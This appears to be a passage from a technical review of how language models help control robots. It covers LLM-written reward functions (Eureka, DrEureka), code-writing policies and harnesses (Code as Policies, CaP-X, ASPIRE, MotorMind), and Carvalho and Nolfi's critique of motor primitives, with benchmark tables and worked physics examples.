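where v is the forward speed, the τ_i are the torques of the motors, and a and b set how much to penalise leaning and effort. Small changes to such a formula matter a great deal. If b is too large, the robot earns most by standing still. If b is too small, it may learn a violent gait that would wear out its motors. Engineers used to find good formulas mainly by trial and error.

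In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward as code, and reinforcement learning uses it to train a controller in simulation. The model then revises the code based on the training results, and the process repeats. Eureka needs a separate measure of success to compare the results, but nobody has a good formula for some goals, such as stable running. In those cases, a person watches the robot and describes in words what should change.

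Most of Eureka's tests were in simulation, although one controller also made a real robot hop. Moving a controller from simulation to a real robot brings back the problem of unknown friction and compliance. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other properties between simulated trials so that the controller has to work across a range of values. Too narrow a range may exclude the real values, while too wide a range makes the controller overcautious or keeps it from learning anything.

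*DrEureka* (2024) had the language model choose both these ranges and the reward. On various real terrains, four-legged robots trained this way moved 34% faster and travelled 20% further than robots trained with human-designed settings. A robotic hand turned a cube nearly four times as often in a fixed time as one trained with human-designed settings, although this comparison uses only DrEureka's best controller. The system also trained a robot to walk on top of a ball, a task for which no earlier settings existed.

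These are contact-rich tasks, and the robots do them with low-level control. The trained network runs the fast feedback loop, so it can respond to a slip while it happens, which a plan rehearsed in a simulator cannot do. The language model finishes its work before the robot takes its first real step, so it cannot detect when the cube slips or help if the ground is softer than anything in the training. Claude had a similar role when it trained a controller for Anthropic.

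In an experiment from September 2026, a language model took the network's place. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, someone had GPT-6 Astra set the joint positions of a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, at 50 Hz. At that rate, 250 calls to the model gave five seconds of walking. The simulator had to pause for every call, whereas a real robot would have had to keep its balance while it waited.

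Astra has been more useful in preparing simulations. Building an accurate copy of a real scene takes an engineer a lot of time. Huxiu reports that Lingxiao Guo gave Astra this job, along with camera views from several angles and the recorded movements of a real robot during a demonstration. Astra worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene, estimated its physical properties and transferred everything to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The copy can simulate contact and replay the recorded movements.

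Replaying recordings of the real robot in the simulator can help check the estimates of properties such as friction. If the real cup slid four centimetres when the robot pushed it and the simulated cup slides six, the simulated friction is probably too low, and Astra or an engineer can raise it. But a recording can only correct estimates for things the robot touched. If the robot never opened the drawer, the friction of the runners remains a guess, and a controller for that drawer will still need to be trained on a wide range of friction values and use feedback from the real handle.

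## CaP-X: programs that call perception and movement functions

SayCan could not move a can slightly to the right unless someone had already given it a skill for moving things slightly to the right. A few months later, also at Google, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, got round this by having the language model write a short program. People still supply the basic functions, such as one that returns an object's position and one that puts an object at a given place. Suppose someone wants the robot to keep moving a red block to the right, five centimetres at a time, for as long as it is to the left of a blue bowl. The model writes something like this:

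```
while position("red block").x < position("blue bowl").x:
    put("red block", position("red block") + 5 cm right)
```

The program looks up both positions again on every pass, so if the block slips or someone moves the bowl, the loop runs a few more or fewer times. A list of skill names cannot express repeating a step until a condition is met. Programs can also include conditions, such as putting the apple down when an orange comes into view, and arithmetic on coordinates. One prompt contained an example that moved a bowl 30 centimetres to the left. When a new instruction asked the robot to move a block "a bit" to the right, the model chose 10 centimetres.

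If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the software asks the model to write it, and repeats this until the code relies only on supplied functions. One supplied function picks up an object and puts it on another, and this function may be a trained network. The grasp is then a ready-made movement, as it was in SayCan. Liang and colleagues also had the model write simple feedback controllers, which Carvalho and Nolfi later made the basis of their method.

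### Taking the ready-made functions away

When such a program works, its success may be due to the model or to the people who wrote the functions it calls. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving the same models more and less helpful functions. They objected that earlier systems relied on functions that do much of a task by themselves, such as one that stacks a list of objects. This example is a little unfair, since the model in *Code as Policies* wrote that function itself. But the objection still holds, because the model wrote it using a ready-made function for putting one object on another.

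CaP-X introduces CaP-Gym, a common programming interface for 187 simulated tasks. Its main benchmark uses seven of them: lifting, stacking and re-stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Twelve language models, the newest from late 2025, wrote programs for these tasks, with 100 trials per task in each of eight tiers.

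Lifting a red cube shows how the functions differ. With high-level functions, the program can be very short:

```
position, angle = find_grasp("red cube")
open_gripper()
move_hand(position, angle)
close_gripper()
move_hand(position + 20 cm up, angle)
```

With low-level functions, the model has to write the contents of `find_grasp` and `move_hand` itself:

```
image, depth = take_picture()
pixels = sam3_text_prompt(image, "red cube")
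points = to_robot_coordinates(pixels, depth)
centre = average(points)
open_gripper()
move_joints(solve_ik(centre, pointing_down))
close_gripper()
move_joints(solve_ik(centre + 20 cm up, pointing_down))
```

Both programs are simplified illustrations, but `sam3_text_prompt` and `solve_ik` are real CaP-X functions. The second version can fail in many more ways. For example, if the model mixes up the camera's coordinates with the robot's, the program runs without an error but the hand misses the object.

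Even the "low-level" functions don't give the language model low-level control. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that belong to the cube. An inverse-kinematics solver computes the joint angles and the program passes them on, so the language model never sets one itself. Each function may also run the robot's controller for many updates before the program reaches its next line. In both versions, the language model issues commands through a program, and existing software makes the fast corrections.

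The tiers vary the functions and the information that the model receives.

| Tier | Functions | Attempts and information |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | One program; exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | One program; positions estimated from camera and depth data |
| S3 | Low-level, with examples of their use | One program; estimated positions |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | One program; estimated positions |
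| M1 | High-level | Several programs in turn; printed output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | As M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | High-level | As M1, plus a text description of the scene and what has changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with examples of their use | As M3 |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Crashes explain only part of the fall, so many low-level programs must have run to the end and still failed the task. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote programs with the same functions and averaged 88.5% success. No model matched this in a single attempt with the low-level functions, but unlike the models in the single-attempt tiers, the researchers could run and repair their programs before the test.

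The tiers that allow several attempts are fairer in this respect, and the models did better in them. Most models improved when they could read the output of their last program and write another. Many added lines that printed where the perception functions had located each object, as a human programmer would. The models did worse when they were given camera images as well as text output than when they were given text output alone. Fu and colleagues suspected that models had rarely learned to combine code with pictures of physical work. The models succeeded most often when a separate vision model turned the images into a text description of what had changed.

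With this description and several attempts, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions than it had in a single attempt using high-level ones. It could even match the results it got with high-level functions and the same feedback. The feedback thus made up for much of what the model lost without the ready-made functions. The finding about images probably applies more to 2025 models than to current ones, since by September 2026 newer models were steering robot arms directly from camera images.

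### CaP-Agent0 and CaP-RL

Fu and colleagues combined the methods that had worked into CaP-Agent0, which needs no further model training. After each program runs, a vision model describes what changed. The system then collects nine candidate programs, either all from one model or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and another model merges them into the next program to run. CaP-Agent0 also has a library of nine helper functions. To make it, the researchers collected the successful low-level programs from the benchmark and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out recurring code.

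Using only low-level functions, CaP-Agent0 roughly matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. But its helper functions came from successes on those same tasks, and the human-written programs had only one attempt per trial, so its results on other tasks are a better guide. On 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that rearranges the objects on a table or changes the instruction, CaP-Agent0 averaged about 18%. The best of three vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks trained on robot data to map images and an instruction directly to movements, averaged about 13%. That VLA succeeded more often than CaP-Agent0 when the objects had moved (25% against 20%), but far less often when the instruction changed (less than 1% against 16%).

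In one simulated household task, CaP-Agent0 picked up a soda can in 72% of 25 trials, the same as a human-written program. In another, it picked up a radio in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for the human-written program, which often drove the robot so close that its camera lost sight of the radio. CaP-Agent0 could move the robot to get a better view.

CaP-RL trains the language model itself. Fu and colleagues took Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small model that writes code, and rewarded it when its programs completed a task in simulation. During training they gave the model high-level functions and exact object positions, because with estimated positions a correct program could fail from a perception error and go unrewarded. They then tested the model with estimated positions, in simulation and on a real Franka arm.

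| Task | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The improvement carried over to the real arm because the model had learned only how to combine functions, and it could call the same functions there. This also means that CaP-RL cannot improve how the arm grips, only when the model calls the grasping function and which numbers it passes.

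### ASPIRE and the 99% result

*英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), an October article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports results from NVIDIA's Jim Fan. He said that his team switched its framework to GPT-6 Astra the day the model was released, and that success rose overnight to 99% on 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks and 100% on selected tasks from two other benchmarks. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) gives Fan's figure as about 99% on all the benchmarks.

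The framework was ASPIRE, a successor to CaP-X from an overlapping team. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), with Fan among the project's leaders, report their own measurements in *ASPIRE* and credit the 99% and 100% scores to Claude Opus 5.5. Astra came close, scoring between 96% and 99% on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, 96% on picking up the radio and the soda can, and between 95% and 100% on the three hardest tasks from Robosuite, the simulator behind CaP-X's seven core tasks. "About 99%" slightly overstates Astra's results.

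ASPIRE gives the model much more detail about failures. For every function call, it records the inputs, the outputs and images from just before and after. In one test, a robot repeatedly failed to reach a radio on a table. The record showed that the camera had found the radio but that the driving function kept returning a planning error. The program was sending the robot to a point within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner rejected as a collision risk. The model rewrote the program to try other directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio. ASPIRE then stored the solution as a written note, also called a skill, for later tasks. If such repairs stop working, it generates several programs, keeps the best and produces variations on them.

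With Claude Opus 4.6, the detailed record raised average success on LIBERO-PRO from 14% to 62%, and the search over different programs raised it to 72%. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Astra reached 96% to 99% without the search. All of these results used the same supplied functions.

The scores also depend on practice. ASPIRE debugs its program for each LIBERO-PRO task on 15 arrangements of the objects, then runs it on 50 new arrangements. CaP-Agent0 has to write a new program for each arrangement, with retries. On longer tasks it had not practised, ASPIRE succeeded 31% of the time using notes from simpler tasks, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents. These results used Opus 4.6, and later models would probably do better.

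Some of the improvement came on tasks that depend on contact. In simulation, success at fitting a nut over a peg rose from 9% with Opus 4.6 to 100% with Opus 5.5. Stronger models also found movements that had no ready-made function. One task was to put a book under a shelf too low for a hand holding the book upright. Opus 4.6 never managed it. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 68% of trials by knocking the book flat and pushing it under, and Astra succeeded in 22% by rolling the book flat, dropping it and pushing it. A model can therefore handle an object in a new way by choosing a sequence of hand positions, without directly controlling the joints or forces.

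The results on a real two-armed robot were more uneven, and drawers were the weak point, as they had been for SayCan. GPT-5.5 wrote and debugged programs for the robot with or without a relevant note from simulation. With a note, the robot put a bowl on a plate in 20 of 20 trials, lifted a can in 19, and opened or pushed a drawer in 11. Without one, it succeeded 20 times with the bowl, 13 times with the can and never with the drawer.

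Lu and colleagues later had Astra solve a Rubik's Cube on the same type of robot. A solver program could supply the list of moves, but Astra had to read the colours from images and work out how to hold and turn the cube with soft grippers. Working slowly did not make it less accurate, because the cube stays still in the gripper. In the first attempt, the cube was still unsolved after 51 minutes. The second attempt took 39 minutes and needed five turns of a face, while the third took 77 minutes and needed 25. The time per turn fell from 17 minutes in the first attempt to three in the last as Astra accumulated notes on things like recovering from a slip.

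Programs written by a language model have also worked well when run without it. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a November preprint on the ACE-CaP-0 system. Its developers used Claude Opus 5.5 to write programs for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, then ran each task 30 times with no model involved, and the programs succeeded in 92% of the trials. To run without the model, a program has to contain a response to anything that might go wrong.

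The supplied functions also limit what a program can do. Lu and colleagues note that if a task needs a kind of sensing or control that none of the functions provides, either the model has to approximate it inefficiently or people have to add a function.

### What other harnesses supply

Three systems from September 2026 differ in what they supply to the language model. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-27B, a language model small enough to run on one workstation. The model controls a real arm through nine operations, including taking a picture, moving the hand, converting a pixel into a position, and lowering the hand until the force changes. The harness has no trained vision network, so the model writes most of its own perception code. The model also receives six written procedures, each for one task with particular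 objects, such as putting a red cylinder into the round hole of a children's shape sorter.

The researchers then asked for variations on these tasks, such as putting a blue cube into the square hole. The robot completed 30 of 45 trials without human intervention. It succeeded in 20 of 25 trials with stacking cups, 3 of 5 with rings on a rod, and 7 of 15 with the sorter, where the blocks had about a millimetre to spare on each side. Talwar and colleagues did not run the trials without the written procedures, so it is unclear how much the procedures helped.

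Contact still relies on a ready-made routine, in which software on the robot's side lowers the hand in small steps, reads the force after each one and stops when the force changes. Yet some of the worst failures came from the model's reasoning, including two where a faster control loop would not have helped. In one trial, the model mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and pushed the cube against it harder and harder until the arm's safety stop cut in. In another, it spent 40 minutes varying either the angle or the position of a triangular block, but never both at once.

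*Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies better perception and lets the model call one tool at a time instead of writing a program. Some tools outline an object, measure its distance or suggest ways to grasp it, and the harness tracks chosen points as the camera moves. Other tools move the hand, with small corrections limited to three centimetres in each direction. The model controls the gripper's position and can take measurements at any time.

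On 60 LIBERO-PRO trials, K1 raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate from 16.7% to 71.7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 63.3% to 93.3%, compared with a simpler harness that supplied only camera images and the robot's state. Without the tools, Gemini often chose the right action but could not locate the objects. In one trial it identified the correct bowl, then swept the gripper back and forth across 14 centimetres while trying to centre it. The two harnesses also differed in other ways, but removing individual tools lowered Gemini's success too. Removing the tracked points caused the largest drop on LIBERO-PRO, from 70% to 40%, because every measurement then went out of date as soon as the hand moved.

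Better perception helped less in tasks that depend on contact. In Robosuite, Gemini with K1 completed every cube trial, but only 65% of wiping trials, 60% of nut-and-peg trials, and 5% of handovers between two arms. In a failed attempt to place a plate, the last corrections moved the hand only 26% and 10% of the requested distance. The model received this feedback but kept issuing small corrections until time ran out. On a real arm, K1 completed eight of nine object placing and sorting trials, with some human guidance in one, while a simpler harness completed one of nine.

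*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out the segmentation model, the grasp suggestions and the generated code, and has the language model issue commands such as "move forward by 12 millimetres". The harness mainly organises the work of this one model, which plans the intermediate goals, proposes a few movements, checks for mistakes while the arm moves, assesses the result and keeps notes. If the model detects a mistake, the harness can cancel the remaining movements, but only after the current one ends.

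With a small, fast model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, MotorMind completed 66.7% of the standard LIBERO-PRO tasks and 53.8% of those with changed objects, positions or instructions. Success on the standard tasks fell to 60% without the final check, 36.7% without replanning and zero without the planner. With GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, the full system reached 83.3%.

In the same tests, CaP-X completed only 13.3% of the standard tasks and 19.2% of the changed ones, even with ten rounds of attempts. Claude Opus 5 took part in both this experiment and ASPIRE's, and the most likely explanation for ASPIRE's better results is that it could practise each task and examine its failures in detail, whereas CaP-X could not. A LIBERO-PRO score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much practice the system had and what its harness supplied. The harness in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) has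 two versions, for this reason or a similar one. In the basic version the model specifies the hand's positions and their timing, and in the other it can also call ready-made routines for grasping and placing.

MotorMind took nearly four minutes per standard task. VLAs that had trained on these tasks took about six seconds, and three of the four succeeded at least 98% of the time, though their success fell to between 51% and 63% when the tasks changed. On a real arm, MotorMind succeeded in 95% of trials, including those in which a person moved the object partway through. The robot had to put a cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or a box, which requires accurate positioning but very little control of force.

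## Carvalho and Nolfi: the argument against motor primitives, and controllers written in advance

CaP-X and its successors move the robot by calling functions that people wrote or trained beforehand. Carvalho and Nolfi think ready-made movements are the wrong building blocks for much of what robots do. In their method, the language model writes the whole controller before the robot moves.

Carvalho and Nolfi make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that systems combining a language model with simulators, digital twins or robots "are not designed to support low-level sensory–motor control", although they suit high-level reasoning, dividing a task into parts, and fields where ready-made actions already exist. SayCan's developers would probably agree. The second, stronger claim is that any system built on predefined motor primitives has "intrinsic limitations" and suits only tasks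 with simple dynamics in which successive actions depend little on each other.

### Behaviour without sharp boundaries

Carvalho and Nolfi's own reason for the stronger claim is that behaviour is only "quasi-modular". An observer can divide it into parts, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, but the parts have no sharp boundaries, and each must be tuned to what comes before and after. For example, if a glass stands upside down and you want to fill it, you will probably grasp it with your thumb pointing down, so that your hand is comfortable once the glass is upright. A primitive called "grasp the glass" would use the same grip whatever came next. If engineers design or train each primitive separately, Carvalho and Nolfi expect the parts to fit together badly and overall performance to suffer.

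Carvalho and Nolfi cite a book on evolution by the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard and Nolfi's own book on robots, *Behavioral and Cognitive Robotics* (2021). Nolfi describes robots that acquire their skills through evolution or learning, with as little human design as possible. The experimenter scores how well the robot does the task and leaves the adaptive process to find both the behaviour and the way to produce it.

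Nolfi's earlier chapter, *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, describes an experiment that shows why this matters for primitives. A small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors had to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay near it. An engineer would probably divide the task into exploring, telling cylinders from walls, and approaching the cylinder or avoiding the wall. The second step is hard because the sensor readings near walls and cylinders largely overlap. Nolfi instead varied the controller's parameters at random and kept the changes that made the robot spend more time near the cylinder.

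The resulting controllers had no part that recognised cylinders. They followed about four rules: turn left if something is on the right, turn right if something is on the left, back away if something is in front, and otherwise go forward. Near a wall, one left turn leads to another until the robot has turned away. Near a cylinder, a left turn puts the cylinder on the robot's other side, which triggers a right turn, and the robot keeps swinging back and forth beside it. This pattern depends on exactly how sharp each turn is, because small differences add up and can break it. An engineer who built "turn left" separately, without testing it beside a cylinder, could easily get the sharpness wrong.

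This shows that a good controller need not contain the parts an observer sees in the behaviour, but not that a controller built from such parts must be bad. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, offers more direct support, since the controllers that performed best were those whose division of the work had emerged through adaptation. But *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, by Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, provides a counterexample from the same field. They divided a rescue into leaving a room, solving a maze to find a teammate, and guiding the teammate back, then evolved a controller for each part separately and combined them. The parts of this task are easy to join, though, because a robot can leave a room in many ways and still be well placed to enter a maze.

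### The cost of stops and delays

The cost of a bad join is easy to calculate in a simple case, which is an illustration and not one of Carvalho and Nolfi's. Suppose a robot's hand has to move a distance d in a straight line, starting and ending at rest, and can speed up or brake by at most a. The fastest way is to speed up for the first half and brake for the second, which takes

t = 2 · √(d / a)

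With acceleration limited to 2 m/s², a hand needs at least 1.41 seconds to move one metre from rest to rest. If the robot has only a primitive that moves the hand half a metre and ends at rest, it must run that primitive twice. Each run takes 1.0 second, so the whole movement takes 2.0 seconds, or 41% longer. The primitive stops the hand at the midpoint, where the fastest movement would reach its top speed of 1.41 metres per second. Dividing the movement into n equal pieces that each end at rest multiplies the time by √n, so ten pieces of ten centimetres take about 4.5 seconds.

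A robot that stops halfway through putting a cup on a table only loses time, but one that stops halfway through throwing a ball fails, because the throw depends on the speed built up in the first half.

Delay is a separate problem, and a falling pole illustrates it well. Imagine a pole one metre long, with all its weight at the top and a hinge at the bottom. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, its lean after t seconds is approximately

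θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t · √(g / L))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length. A pole released at 1 degree leans about 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11.5 degrees after one second. It is lying flat after about 1.7 seconds. A uniform rod of the same length falls faster and reaches about 23 degrees in the first second. A controller that corrects the pole 50 times a second never has to deal with more than a slight lean, while one that acts once a second faces a lean more than ten times the original.

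Carvalho and Nolfi mention delay as a reason to write the controller in advance, so that the language model plays no part while the robot moves. They do not use it as an argument against primitives. Delay favours primitives if the alternative is a language model that issues every motor command, at the rates Anthropic measured in its 2026 experiment. SayCan's picking network, for example, ran its own feedback loop while the language model was idle. Delay hurts a primitive-based system mainly between movements, while the robot waits for the model to choose the next one. But even a very fast model cannot correct a slipping grip if it gets no touch or force readings.

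### What a fixed list can cost

A further objection is that a robot with a fixed list of movements can do only what the list allows. Carvalho and Nolfi don't develop this objection, but reinforcement learning has a theory of it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call a ready-made sub-behaviour an option and define it by the situations in which it can start, the rule by which it chooses actions, and the condition that ends it. SayCan's "pick up the sponge" fits this definition. A trained network chooses the actions, and the network's stop signal ends the behaviour.

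Let O be the set of options a robot has. The best total reward it can expect from state s, choosing only from O, is

V*_O(s) = max over o in O of E[ r + γ^k · V*_O(s′) ]

Here r is the reward collected while option o runs, k is the number of time steps it takes, s′ is the state in which it ends, and γ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let V*(s) be the highest value the robot could achieve from s if it chose a basic action afresh at every time step. V*_O(s) can never exceed V*(s), because every sequence of options is also a sequence of basic actions. Many sequences of basic actions match no sequence of options, so the robot can lose reward by choosing only from the fixed list, and V*(s) − V*_O(s) is the amount it loses.

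Sutton and colleagues show that options can speed up planning. Their first example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, with eight options that each lead from a room to one of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner using these options found the best route from every square after two rounds of calculation. In the same two rounds, a planner using single steps found routes only from squares near the goal. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, a robot with only the hallway options could reach it only by chance, while walking between hallways. Adding single steps to the options solved this problem and kept most of the gain in speed.

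In another example, similar to the seam calculation, a program has to push a weight from position 0 to position 2 and bring it to rest there as quickly as possible. It has one option that brings the weight to rest at 1, and another that takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. Using the first and then the second takes more than 200 time steps, because the weight has to nearly stop halfway.

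The remedy is to interrupt an option before it ends. At every time step, the program compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never makes the expected result worse, and improves it whenever there is some chance of a worthwhile switch. With interruptions, the weight arrives in 121 steps. In a navigation task with seven landmarks, a route that went all the way to each landmark took 600 steps, an interrupted route that cut the corners took 474, and the best possible took 425.

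So better switching can recover much of what a fixed list loses, without changing the skills on it. For a robot, the comparison has to run much faster than a language model can reply, but a small program could do it. SayCan's value function already estimated from a camera image whether a grasp would succeed, but the system consulted it only between skills. Interrupting skills cannot add one that the list lacks, such as wiping in SayCan's case.

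### Replies on behalf of primitives

The simplest reply is that a primitive can take parameters. Suppose the half-metre movement in the seam example accepts a final speed as well as a distance. The first call can then end at 1.41 metres per second, the second can start from that speed, and the whole movement takes 1.41 seconds again. This works only if whoever makes the first call knows what starting speed the second needs.

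Van der Merwe and Jha (2025), in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, tested whether a language model can choose such numbers for fast movements. They point out that most robot tasks given to language models are quasi-static, meaning slow enough that momentum hardly matters. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm strikes a puck of unknown size and friction so that it slides to a target. The strike is a ready-made motion with three adjustable numbers for direction, distance and duration. After each attempt, GPT-4o receives the three numbers, how far the puck missed, and 20 similar cases with the right correction for each. It then outputs its own correction.

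The average miss was less than half that of the best alternative tested. When a real robot rolled a billiard ball to a target in the same way, it missed by an average of 17 pixels in the camera image, compared with 34 when a simple linear model chose the corrections. But the linear model did slightly better when the puck's target varied, and random search did equally well on one of the two rope-swinging tasks. Still, a primitive with three adjustable numbers handled these tasks, even though they depend heavily on dynamics. The language model corrected only the next strike, not the one in progress, which is enough for a task that the robot can repeat.

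A language model can also adjust a primitive that reacts while it runs. In *SAS-Prompt*, Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues (2025) started with a table-tennis robot whose controller could hit the ball but not aim it. The controller sets the speeds of eight motors, and the language model chooses eight factors that multiply those speeds. In a test on the real robot, the model received records of 100 earlier strokes and an instruction, such as to hit the ball as far left as possible, and chose the factors from the stroke that best matched the instruction. The ball tended to land in the right area, though not very precisely. The fast controller still tracked and hit the ball, so the language model didn't have to respond quickly.

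Primitives can also overlap. In the "dual dynamics" scheme that Jaeger set out in a tutorial on behaviour-based robots, a higher level configures the whole lower level, which then runs without supervision, rather than calling the lower behaviours one after another. Each behaviour has a subsystem that turns it on or off. Primitives can be learned, too. Sutton and colleagues describe how a program can improve an option, such as opening a door, by practising it. If the program practises within the larger task, the option can adapt to what follows, as Carvalho and Nolfi want.

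Finally, many useful tasks don't require fast decisions. Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, collected 30 everyday tasks from other robotics papers, such as wiping a plate with a sponge and opening a bottle cap. They gave GPT-4 no motor primitives, only programs that located objects. GPT-4 wrote code that generated the gripper's entire path, and a real arm followed the path open loop. The robot tried each task five times and completed most of the tasks at least once. Code worked better than a plain list of positions for complicated paths. The robot succeeded at drawing shapes such as a circle or a star 60% of the time with code and 10% with a list.

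Kwon and colleagues' result partly supports Carvalho and Nolfi, because the model planned movements without a list of skills. But it also used no sensory feedback during the movement, whereas Carvalho and Nolfi's controllers compute every action from the current sensor readings. A planned path and an ordinary position controller were often enough to wipe a plate with a sponge.

Together, the replies weaken the claim that the problem is "intrinsic". Stops between movements come from a particular way of designing primitives, and better designs can remove them. The objection still holds when the transition between two movements depends on many quantities at once, such as speed, grip, angle and force. The caller then has to set so many numbers, and revise them so often, that it is doing the controller's work.

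### From a strategy to a controller

To avoid motor primitives, Carvalho and Nolfi have the language model write a program that converts sensor readings directly into motor commands. Other researchers avoid primitives by training a model on robot data. Carvalho and Nolfi object that collecting this data is laborious. In the example they cite, it took 13 robots and 17 months.

Their method begins with a description in words of the robot's body, its sensors and motors, and the goal. The language model then goes through three steps:

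1. It proposes a general strategy.
2. It turns the strategy into IF-THEN rules.
3. It turns the rules into a Python function that takes the current sensor readings and returns an action.

Carvalho and Nolfi report getting poor results when they asked for the Python code straight away. If the code crashes, the model has up to ten chances to repair it.

A simulator then runs the function over several attempts and scores it. In the next round, the model receives the current, previous and best strategies so far with their scores, along with the last 20 steps of sensor readings and actions from one attempt. It comments on what went wrong, revises the rules and writes a new function. The descriptions leave out facts such as the length of the pole and the strength of the push, so the model has to work out the right thresholds from the results.

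The main test was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart goes too far to one side, or after 500 time steps, which represent ten seconds. The score is the number of steps the attempt lasts. CartPole is so common in textbooks and online tutorials that a language model might remember a solution. Carvalho and Nolfi therefore changed the codes for left and right in one version, and in another they also converted every sensor reading to a whole number between −50 and 50.

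One run with Qwen2.5, on the version with converted readings, shows how the revision works. The model's first set of nine rules covered the lean of the pole, its speed, and the position and speed of the cart. But the first two rules were to push right if the pole leans right and left if it leans left. Since the pole nearly always leans one way or the other, the program almost never reached the remaining seven, and it averaged only 50 steps. Later versions averaged 116 and 297. In the log of the version that scored 116, the cart was pushed back and forth while the pole tipped steadily further until it passed the limit. The fourth version scored the full 500 in every attempt. Its main rules, slightly simplified, were these:

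```
if lean > 3 or turning_speed > 5:
    push right
elif lean < -3 or turning_speed < -5:
    push left
elif lean > 0:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

The important change is that the program now uses the pole's turning speed. If the pole still leans slightly left but is swinging quickly to the right, the program already pushes right to catch it. The k_d term in an ordinary joint controller does the same job. An engineer would have included turning speed at once, but the model got there by trial and error. At one point it mistakenly described a pole with a negative angle, which meant a lean to the left, as leaning right. Carvalho and Nolfi found errors of this kind in every run, but the bad rules that resulted usually showed up in the scores.

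### Results and comparisons

Carvalho and Nolfi compared five open models with 70 to 123 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment ten times. The models had up to 100 rounds to improve their CartPole controllers. The table shows each model's average scores in the first and best rounds, at its best setting for randomness.

| Model | Changed action codes: first | Changed action codes: best | Readings also converted: first | Readings also converted: best |
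|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 344 | 500 | 246 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43 | 425 | 18 | 500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 484 | 71 | 496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 13 | 496 | 19 | 472 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 9 | 430 | 42 | 415 |

Every model improved greatly, and GPT-oss reached the maximum in all 20 runs. Carvalho and Nolfi take the low first scores as evidence that the models were not reproducing memorized solutions. This is convincing for Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, but less so for GPT-oss. When only the action codes had changed, GPT-oss wrote a perfect controller in the first round of four of its ten runs, and renaming left and right does little to disguise a famous problem. But a model that has memorized the principle still has to find thresholds that suit the altered readings.

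They also note that DeepSeek-R1 did relatively badly for a model that is strong in mathematics, and suggest that control requires a different kind of reasoning. One model is weak evidence for that, especially since the version they used has about a tenth of the parameters of the full DeepSeek-R1.

Carvalho and Nolfi then tested the two best models on five more tasks. Inverted Pendulum resembles CartPole but lets the controller vary the force. In Acrobot, the controller has to swing up a bar made of two connected parts. In the two Mountain Car tasks, it has to rock a weak car out of a valley, with a fixed force in one and a variable force in the other. In Pendulum, it has to swing up a single bar and keep it upright, using a motor too weak to lift the bar in one go. Higher scores are better on every task, and the last column gives the scores that Carvalho and Nolfi cite as typical of modern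 reinforcement learning.

| Task | GPT-oss, first | GPT-oss, best | Qwen2.5, best | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −500 | −77 | −108 | −138 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 12 | 739 | 830 | 950 |
| Mountain Car, fixed force | −200 | −112 | −166 | −110 |
| Mountain Car, variable force | −100 | 95 | 62 | 90 |
| Pendulum | −1,725 | −190 | −912 | −263 |

The models differed most on Pendulum. The penalty at each step is the square of the bar's angle from upright, plus smaller amounts for speed and effort. A bar that hangs straight down for all 200 steps would score about −1,974, so GPT-oss's first controllers did little better than leaving the motor off. Its best controllers got the bar up and mostly kept it there, while Qwen2.5's best were far from doing so. The task also includes the kind of transition between movements that Carvalho and Nolfi worry about, because the swing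 has to bring the bar to the top slowly enough for balancing to take over. GPT-oss handled both the swing and the balancing in one program.

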